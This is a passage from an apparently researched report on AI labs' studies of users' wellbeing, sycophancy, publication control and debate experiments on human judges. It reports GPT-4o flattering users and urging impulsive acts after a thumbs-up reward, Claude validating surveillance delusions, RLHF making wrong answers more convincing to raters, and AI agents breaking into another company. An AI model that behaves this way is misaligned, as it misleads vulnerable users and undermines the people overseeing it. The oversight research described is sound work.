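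Even a risk with many tests could be poorly measured. Of the 95 tests for toxic language and for the way models represent social groups, 23% measured bias by whether a model associated occupations with men or women. This approach came partly from two benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, which were developed in research on whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Developers reused them as general tests of bias, and others then built similar tests for image generators. Another benchmark was meant to measure harmful stereotypes but included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

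The survey covered only English-language publications, and companies often don't publish their user testing, so it is better evidence of which tests outsiders could use than of all the testing the labs did. It also ended about two months after the three-layer framework came out, too soon to show whether the framework had changed anything.

More recent papers describe the same imbalance without repeating the count. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds that many evaluations still focus purely or mainly on technical matters. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that current methods can't fully capture harms that develop over long use. It also notes that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved human data. That category is much broader than safety tests on users.

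### Predicting what AI assistants will do

In April 2024, 57 authors from DeepMind, other parts of Google and several universities published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length report on AI assistants that plan and carry out tasks for their users. They called their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". Such assistants were only just appearing, so there were few studies of how people used them. But if researchers waited for better evidence, the technology might be hard to change by then.

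The report treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can serve one of them at another's expense. For example, if every assistant books tables at three restaurants in case its user's plans change, each user gains a little, but soon nobody can find a table.

It also separates trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment. A user may correctly believe that an assistant can find the cheapest flight but wrongly assume that it will recommend that flight if its developer earns a commission on another. An experiment on trust would therefore have to measure the two separately.

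Gabriel and colleagues drew on psychology, economics, sociology, political science, ecology and philosophy, as well as computer science. The author list gives employers but not fields, so it doesn't show how many of them were social scientists. The authors acknowledged the main limit of their method, which is that experiments could further clarify many of the report's "empirical conjectures". The report's evaluation chapter recommends the same three layers of testing as the 2023 framework.

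### How DeepMind tested its own models

The same month, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) described how DeepMind had tested Gemini. The model's developers ran some tests regularly to track their progress. Before a release, DeepMind ran others with prompts the developers hadn't seen, because developers who know the questions can raise the score without making the model safer.

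Most of this testing was at the capability layer. The teams mainly used automated benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions about bias, and used classifiers that imitated human raters to keep up with the volume of tests. People also tried to provoke Gemini into unsafe answers, adapting their approach to its replies, but these tests were designed to find faults in the model, not to measure how its answers affected the people testing it.

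By 2026 DeepMind had tested human interaction on a large scale in its study of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro. Canfer Akbulut, the first author, had also worked on the 2024 survey and the assistants report, where she helped identify the gap that this study partly addressed. DeepMind's experiments on group deliberation also measured effects on people, but they were designed to test a tool for finding agreement.

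The manipulation study shows that DeepMind can run this kind of test on a current model, but not that every release gets one.

### Naming a risk and measuring it

One criticism of this research is that it can substitute classification for measurement. A company that publishes a careful list of harms may seem to have dealt with them when it has only named them. Rauh and colleagues largely agree, writing that identifying harms isn't enough to predict risk, which also depends on how severe and likely each harm is and whom it affects.

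The argument for risk taxonomies is that someone has to name a harm before anyone can test for it or notice that a test is missing. The 2024 survey could identify risks that had no tests only because it started from a list of risks. Naming a gap has also led to new tests at DeepMind. An internal council of senior staff reviewed early models that handled both images and text and found that the company needed better ways to measure bias in them. Researchers then developed some.

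This is a good defence of the 2021 taxonomy, which its authors called a first step, but a weaker defence of producing another. The 2024 survey has nearly the same six areas, some under new names, so by then the main shortage was of experiments. Outside researchers have also continued to add frameworks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out to assess how resilient a society is to AI risks, and so narrow the gap that DeepMind's researchers identified.

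Rauh and colleagues also saw no need for new methods, and recommended established ones from the social sciences and from research on how people use computers. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues had written that developers might not use these methods because behavioural experiments are slow and expensive, and need skills and ethical review that AI companies may lack. Irving and Askell had wanted OpenAI to hire social scientists for much the same reason.

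### Where an oversight experiment would fit

In their account of testing Gemini, Weidinger and colleagues asked whether a user will believe false information or recognise it as false. This is close to the first question in the 2019 paper, about how good people are as judges. An oversight experiment, which tests how well people can supervise an AI, could answer Weidinger's question at the human interaction layer. The experimenter would show people true and false answers, ask which they accept, and test whether an AI critic or a debate improves their judgement. Bridgers's study of raters with a fact-checking assistant had roughly this design.

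The results would also matter at the capability layer. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues noted that testers treat human ratings as ground truth for most risks, and that automated tests are often trained on those ratings. If the raters miss mistakes, the capability scores will be wrong too.

Suppose an oversight experiment finds that raters reject 60% of false answers but also 10% of true ones. They then rate a new model whose true error rate, e, is unknown. The share of answers they reject, m, will be

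m = 0.6e + 0.1(1 − e)

which gives

e = (m − 0.1) / 0.5.

If the raters reject 15% of the answers, the model's actual error rate is 10%, but without the experiment the company would report 15%. If the raters reject 30%, the actual rate is 40%, so the company would make a bad model look better than it is.

The correction works only if raters judge the new model's answers as well as they judged those in the experiment. They may do worse if the model is more persuasive or the subject is harder, so the correction depends on whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, a question from the 2019 paper.

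## Studies of users' wellbeing and emotional reliance

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also study whether people who confide in a chatbot become lonelier, come to depend on it or start to believe things that aren't true. The largest project so far is a pair of papers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in spring 2025.

### Classifiers, surveys and trials

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used three methods, each of which can show something the others can't.

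The first was to run classifiers over real conversations. A language model reads a conversation and answers a question about it, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". OpenAI wrote 25 of these questions. Five are broad, covering subjects such as loneliness and dependence, and the model answers the more specific ones only if the answer to a related broad question is yes. OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. This shows what people say to a chatbot when nobody has assigned them a topic, but not how they feel afterwards.

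OpenAI showed an 11-question survey to heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and to a random sample of voice users, and 4,076 people replied. Respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the emotional classifiers more often, which suggests that both methods were measuring something real. But that comparison included only about 400 people, and people who answer a pop-up survey may differ from those who close it.

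The third method was a randomised trial, which assigns people to different versions of a chatbot by chance and so can show what effects the chatbot causes. Trials are expensive, and people may not behave naturally when a researcher has chosen their chatbot. OpenAI thought people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so it recruited volunteers instead of changing ChatGPT for some customers without telling them.

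The trial was useful for studying voice mode because participants couldn't choose between voice and text. Among ordinary users, most of the classifiers found emotional content three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, text conversations were more emotional overall. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which a lab with only the usage data might have mistaken for an effect of voice itself.

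### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. They paid each participant $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

The study combined three versions of ChatGPT with three tasks, for a total of nine conditions. One version used only text, one had a neutral, professional voice, and one had a warmer, more expressive voice. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

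Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. The first three columns of results below compare randomly assigned groups, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. The last column shows only a correlation, since participants chose how much to talk beyond the daily minimum.

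| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open-ended talk | People who used it longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | Lonelier |
| Socialising (0–5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | More dependent |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | More problematic use |

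The groups differed very little, by at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Most people scored near the bottom of the scale, and average dependence was 1.45 after the first week.

The adjustment for time may also make the voices look better than they are. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. Suppose a voice lowers dependence by 0.1 among people who talk for the same amount of time, but also leads people to talk longer, which raises dependence by 0.1. The voice then makes no difference overall, but the adjusted comparison shows a benefit. A company deciding whether to release the voice would want to know the overall effect.

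More than 60% of the recruits didn't finish. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is reassuring, but the people who gave up on a dull chatbot may not resemble those who gave up on an upsetting one. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any earlier change.

Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues couldn't say whether ChatGPT was responsible, because no group went without a chatbot and the time of year could have had the same effect.

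The link between heavy use and poor wellbeing attracts the most concern and is the hardest result to interpret. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, and people who used it more saw a larger fall in their socialising. The second correlation was 0.22, so usage accounts for about 5% of the variation. Heavy use may reduce time with friends, or people may talk to ChatGPT more when their friends are away. Even the most active participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

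Among ordinary users, emotional use was similarly concentrated. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode and found that most rarely or never triggered any given classifier for emotional content, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group, so the researchers recommended studying it separately.

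### The update that flattered people

OpenAI had collected most of these data by 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

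The cause was a reward OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". But according to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI went ahead because users liked the model in a comparison with the old version.

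Irving and Askell had warned in 2019 that a model learns whatever its judges reward. In this case the judges were ordinary users, many of whom rewarded flattery. The testers who had doubts turned out to be better judges than the much larger group of users, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' judgment.

### Clinicians and advisers

Over the following months, families and journalists reported suicides and delusions among people who had talked to chatbots at length. OpenAI turned to people with clinical training, mostly as outside advisers. In October 2025 it announced an eight-member council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). It had already consulted many of the members informally that year. The members work in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. Their job is to advise the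 company and help define a healthy relationship with AI.

OpenAI also drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 of them wrote model answers to mental health questions, rated ChatGPT's replies or gave other advice. Their work was similar to that of the raters who trained InstructGPT, but they had much more relevant expertise. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. InstructGPT's raters had agreed about as often on ordinary requests, so the mental health questions weren't easy even for experts.

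Fewer people are known to have done this work as employees. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to emotional dependence and distress, then moved to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Dr Declan Grabb, a safety researcher at OpenAI, hosted a panel of clinicians for the company's event *AI in Clinical Mental Health*.

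OpenAI said the clinicians' work and other changes had reduced unsuitable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, measured against its own guidelines. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. Both figures describe the model's replies, and OpenAI didn't report whether users were any better off.

### From a small percentage to half a million people

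In its October report, OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group.

ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer pointed out, so the first rate gives

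800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week.

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for each of the other two groups.

These figures estimate how many people a classifier would flag, and OpenAI warned that some would be false positives. When a condition is rare, even a very good classifier makes many of these errors. Suppose 500 people in every million show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people, it flags 700 per million in total. That is a rate of 0.07%, when the true rate is 0.05%, and three in seven of the people flagged don't show these signs.

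The rates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any group of 800 million will be having a mental health crisis. To find out whether ChatGPT makes crises more common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar non-users, or follow people from before they started using it.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits were filed in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions, even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

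Soon afterwards, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to demand better safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, they argue that flattering and delusional answers have harmed people with no known vulnerability as well as children and people with mental illness.

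On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from its own staff (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that several states had subpoenaed the company about the safety of its users (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

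OpenAI has publicly defended itself by saying that it has built protections and keeps improving them. It says it tries to predict users' ages and gives a more protective version of ChatGPT to minors and to anyone whose age is uncertain. Parents have tools to monitor their children's use, and ChatGPT directs people in difficulty to outside help. "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back", the company said in a statement quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). It had introduced parental controls in September 2025, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

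Many of these measures are recent, so they bear more on whether ChatGPT is safe now than on what OpenAI knew earlier. The published research is unlikely to settle the individual cases either. The 28-day trial compared versions of ChatGPT among paid volunteers with an average age of 40, and Phang and colleagues say they didn't directly study vulnerable users.

### Support and advice from Claude

Anthropic has relied mainly on Clio, its conversation analysis tool, for these studies. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covered about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% were affective, meaning that the user wanted something like personal advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually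 to protect the person from harm.

People's messages became slightly more positive during these conversations. Anthropic found this reassuring, but acknowledged that people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language. Someone could therefore sound more positive by the end without feeling better. The study also left out delusions and didn't look at dependence, because Anthropic hadn't followed individual users over time.

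Anthropic returned to the subject in April 2026 with *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a study of sycophancy that Vallone co-wrote. It examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but the rate was 25% for questions about relationships and 38% for spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user argued with it, compared with 9% where the user didn't.

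Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios for training new models. To test the models, it then had them continue real conversations in which an older Claude had flattered someone. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic couldn't say how much the scenarios had helped. Still, few of the labs' studies of users have led so directly to a change in a model.

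### When people like being misled

The Anthropic study closest to the concerns of the 2019 paper examines conversations that could weaken people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that a person would come to believe something false, let Claude decide what was right or wrong, or let it make personal decisions for them.

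Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude told people over dozens of messages that they were right to think they were under surveillance, and treated technical glitches as proof. Milder cases were more common, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms.

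These figures are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, from none to severe, and two people choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. A one-level difference can also separate mild from moderate, and the 8% includes only moderate and severe cases.

The researchers then looked at conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which someone seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when Claude had apparently led people to judge or act against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them said afterwards that they should have listened to their own intuition.

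A thumbs-down can therefore warn a lab about harm the user has noticed, but a user who still believes a false answer may rate it highly. This makes a wellbeing problem an oversight problem too, because someone who has come to trust a flattering model is less likely to question it, and their approval may help train the next one. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to invite these harms, it neither encouraged them much nor reliably discouraged them.

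None of these studies measured how well people judge when to trust a chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, but didn't test whether that trust was deserved, as it can be when a chatbot is accurate. Sharma and colleagues did examine whether people were being misled, but they used Claude to judge this from the conversations alone, with no independent record of the facts.

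The 28-day trial could have included such a test. Suppose the researchers show each participant 100 ChatGPT answers in the first week, knowing that 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A typical person rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, and so judges 84 correctly. After a month with a flattering version, the same person sees 100 similar answers and rejects only 6 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones. The person again judges 84 correctly, but now accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 8. An experimenter who looked only at the total would miss this change, so the two kinds of mistake need separate scores. The trial could also have shown whether flattery was the cause by giving one group a flattering version and another a blunter one.

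## Data access, publication and influence inside the labs

Only OpenAI could run classifiers over three million ChatGPT conversations, and only Anthropic could rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Access to such data is the main thing a lab can offer a social scientist that a university can't. But the company controls the data, decides what its employees may publish and can ignore what they find.

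### What a lab offers

Ganguli told Field that at Anthropic he can study usage data and privileged information he couldn't get elsewhere. He also prefers how people work there. In his view, academics with the same training tend to work on many problems, while his team has people with different training work on the same problem. When Handa and Huang were choosing between Anthropic and MIT, he asked what they hoped to accomplish in a PhD, and they listed things his team was already working on. He warned them that at a university they would mostly work alone.

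Lab employees can also study new systems early. Anthropic (2026) argues in its Institute's research agenda that studying AI's effects on security, the economy and society requires close contact with the most advanced systems. This is true of some questions, such as how work changes for a new model's first users, but less true of the labour market as a whole, since Bick and colleagues learned a good deal about AI at work by surveying workers.

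Pay is another attraction. Field reported that industry salaries often reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, with stock options that may be worth millions. According to Tiku, the economists Jones, Imas and Korinek are all on leave from their universities, so they didn't have to give up their posts.

The labs' data may be less useful than outsiders think. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, had pushed it to share data on how people use ChatGPT. When policymakers approached her at a summit in India in February 2026, she had to explain the limits of these data. They won't show, for example, that an employer is about to replace an outsourced worker with an AI agent, because that worker may never have used ChatGPT.

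### Who decides what comes out

Handa and Huang's main worry about joining Anthropic was that academics might be freer to publish findings that embarrass AI labs. Ganguli answered that, in his experience, the team could publish such findings even when they revealed something the company needed to fix. He told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by Anthropic's leadership. McCain said he had been surprised by how open the team could be about failures in the company's safety monitoring.

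Anthropic's publications give this account some support. They report mistakes that Clio found in the company's classifiers, Claude's tendency to side with users in relationship disputes, and conversations in which Claude encouraged delusions. But the company must approve the team's work. Public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit to Anthropic's office, and employees are unlikely to criticise their leaders in front of them. Team members said only that they had no tangible reason to worry so far.

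Readers also can't tell from published papers what a company has held back. Suppose a lab's researchers complete 20 sound studies of AI's effects, 10 finding a benefit and 10 finding harm. If the company approves nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, three quarters of the 12 published studies are favourable. Every published paper is accurate, and the researchers can truthfully say that the company lets them publish bad news.

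Employees of social media companies have alleged this sort of selection or leaked evidence of it. Tiku notes that, over the past decade, people who worked on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube said research on possible harm to users had stayed private. Carson said former academics had sent him papers their new employers wouldn't release. He compared the labs to Exxon, which he said would never let an employee write freely about climate change. He declined to name the firms, so nobody can check whether they suppressed the papers for being unwelcome, confidential or poor.

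### The economists who left OpenAI

OpenAI's economic research team used to belong to AGI Readiness, a group led by Miles Brundage that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very advanced AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up the group as Brundage left. The economists moved under Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage said he wanted more freedom and more time for issues that affect the whole industry.

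The dispute over publication became public in December 2025, when WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing research on AI's negative economic effects, and that at least two members of the economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them was Tom Cunningham, who had co-written the company's large study of ChatGPT use and left that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises the WIRED report.

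OpenAI rejected the charge. After Cunningham's departure, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the results and build solutions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team does rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption, and that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

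Kwon's argument supports doing more than publishing, but it doesn't justify publishing less. Still, the public evidence that OpenAI blocked papers is thin. It consists mainly of unnamed sources and an internal message, and nobody has released a blocked paper. OpenAI had also published uncomfortable results before. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper with three OpenAI authors, estimated that AI could affect a large number of jobs.

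Two of OpenAI's job advertisements suggest different roles for its economists. *Researcher, Economic Impacts* calls very advanced AI a potential source of economic disruption and places the job within policy research. An advertisement for a senior economist describes the team as OpenAI's "central hub for understanding and communicating" AI's economic implications and says it helps shape the company's strategy. A team with that second role could easily come under pressure to present results favourably. But economists everywhere communicate their findings, and the advertisements are undated, so they are weak evidence that the economists' role has changed.

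### Hitzig's move to Anthropic

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). She had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models.

She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. She worried that advertising based on people's conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. People had told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, which require clear labels and forbid advertisements from influencing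 the chatbot's answers. She was less confident about later ones, because the revenue would give the company a reason to override its own rules, as she believed had happened at Facebook.

Hitzig objected in the essay that OpenAI no longer seemed to be asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She didn't complain about censorship, and her CoVal study had come out only weeks earlier. She wanted an independent board, including user representatives, with binding authority over how the company uses conversations for advertising.

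The job Anthropic announced for Zoë Hitzig in March links economic research to model training, which is a more direct route from research to product, but in her essay she explains only why she left OpenAI. She mentioned Anthropic's promise never to run advertisements on Claude, and noted that Claude had far fewer users and made money differently. She is also due to become an assistant professor, according to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*.

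### Two findings and what became of them

The Societal Impacts team found spam accounts that Anthropic's classifiers had missed, which led the company to change its safeguards. The researchers published the failure so that other companies could look for similar gaps, and Field reports that Anthropic then stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse.

This finding was easy to act on because the classifiers were plainly wrong, Anthropic had nothing to gain from the spam, and the team responsible for stopping it sat a few rows of desks away.

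Usage analysis has also helped Anthropic train Claude to refuse fewer requests, according to an employee quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Staff look at the topics people bring to Claude, hire people to write new examples on those topics and generate others with AI, so they don't have to train the model on users' own conversations.

Durmus's first paper at Anthropic compared a model's answers with the opinions of people in different countries. The answers were closest to opinions in the US and some European and South American countries. The researchers warned that such models might not represent the world's views fairly, but no change to Claude is publicly linked to the paper.

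Anthropic may have used the result without announcing it, but the result is much harder to act on than an error that a team could simply correct. Someone would have to decide whether Claude should match the average person in the world, adapt to each user's country or avoid giving opinions at all, and each choice would displease some customers.

Most of the team told Field that they would like Anthropic to use their research more, in its models and in products such as Claude Code. Ganguli meets the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discuss how to do this. It may be difficult partly because executives rarely assign the team's projects. The team can choose its own questions, but there may be nobody waiting for the answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing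 how to do so.

### Letting outsiders check the work

The simplest safeguard is an outside co-author. OpenAI worked with Deming, the Harvard economist, on its study of ChatGPT use and with the MIT Media Lab on the 28-day trial. Google DeepMind's report on AI assistants also had university authors. A professor doesn't depend on the lab for a salary and can refuse to sign a misleading paper, but one who wants more of the company's data still has a reason to keep it happy.

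A lab can give outsiders more control by letting them choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. In its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregated results, which they analysed themselves. It also carried out privacy and legal reviews, according to Webull, and admitted that the arrangement made the research slower and more expensive.

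OpenAI started a similar scheme for economists, the Economic Research Exchange, in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) promised "credible, independent evidence" from projects with agreed milestones, data-handling rules and a review process. It judges proposals partly on how well they fit the programme's priorities. It didn't say in the announcement whether it could block publication of a finished study, which is the term that matters most to a researcher with an unwelcome result.

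Both companies also release data. Anthropic publishes figures from its Economic Index and the aggregated results of the outside studies, and OpenAI publishes Signals. Outsiders can use this data to check a calculation or ask a new question, but they can't check whether the model classified the original conversations correctly. Hitzig's CoVal dataset is more useful for checking because it includes the prompts and the criteria that participants rated.

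Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their question and method before they see the results, would help readers account for unpublished studies. If the lab in the earlier example had registered all 20 of its studies, readers would know that eight were missing and could work out that the share of favourable results was between 9 in 20, if all the missing studies found harm, and 17 in 20, if none did. That range is wide, but it would stop readers from taking the published 75% at face value. OpenAI's announcement of the Exchange contains no preregistration requirement.

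Labs also pay for outside research. Anthropic pledged $200 million for work on AI's economic impact (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). The money could support studies that need no company data, but it could also make more academics dependent on a lab. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that the prospect of a job can limit what people study and recommend even before they apply. He said most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic.

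In June 2025 Korinek was advising Anthropic without pay to maintain his independence as a researcher, according to UVA Darden (2025). Nine months later he joined its staff. He is on leave from the university, which makes it easier for him to quit if he disagrees with the company but doesn't give him the right to publish its data.

Outside evaluators have similar ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises an alliance of 12 research organisations, including METR, that called for labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of these groups share staff and board members with one another and with the industry, and have grown with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. These ties are a good reason to disclose funding and seek evaluators from elsewhere, but they don't show that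 anyone altered a finding. Cunningham's move to METR is one such tie, and he reportedly left OpenAI for more freedom to publish.

Contact with an outside evaluator can cause conflict. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. None of the three was a social scientist, but an economist who shares unpublished results with a colleague outside the company could face the same dispute over what counts as sensitive.

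Some researchers prefer not to join the labs. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as professors and students leave universities for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation studying AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she was confident that the economists Google and Anthropic had hired would push for more data. But she said few experts know the technology this well and also have the public's trust, so it would be a loss if those who joined a lab could no longer speak freely.

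## What has been learned about human judges since 2020

Experiments on human judges don't need a lab's user data, so anyone who can recruit participants can run them. Universities, small research companies and AI labs have all done so since 2020, but they haven't answered Irving and Askell's question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed, and its own experiment with 507 people is also hard to interpret.

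### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Researchers often test an oversight method by sandwiching, an approach that Irving and Askell anticipated in their paper. A non-expert uses the method to supervise an AI, and the researchers check whether the non-expert's answers become as good as an expert's. If so, experts might be able to use the same method to supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

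Julian Michael described a common version of debate in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The "experts" are people or models that have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't seen. They argue about a question on the story, and the judge picks an answer.

The first results were negative. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested debates with one round of arguments and then with two, and neither helped people answer hard questions about a text.

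Michael and colleagues (2023) at New York University had better results with longer debates and more skilled debaters. They hired half of the university's debating team. The debaters could read the whole story and show the judge quotes certified as genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single consultant, who had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing a consultant, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

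Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, and people again judged better after a debate than after a consultancy. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge got better at finding the truth. With consultants the trend went the other way, but Michael pointed out a problem with this comparison. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge would be right in 90% of the cases where the consultant is honest and 10% of those where it isn't, which averages out at 50%, the same as guessing, and is not hard for debate to beat.

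All of these experiments used stories, and the judge's main handicap was not having the text. A genuine quote can do much to fix that. But someone supervising an AI scientist may have every relevant document and still not understand them. DeepMind tried debate on other tasks, including ones with no hidden text, using weaker models as a cheap substitute for human judges. Michael found the results a little disappointing.

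Judges who do well in an experiment may also do worse once a lab trains a model on their verdicts. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters approve 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 60 right, but the raters now approve 26 of the wrong answers. Their approval rate has risen from 70% to 80%, so a lab without the correct answers would conclude that the model had improved.

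### Deferring to a model that is usually right

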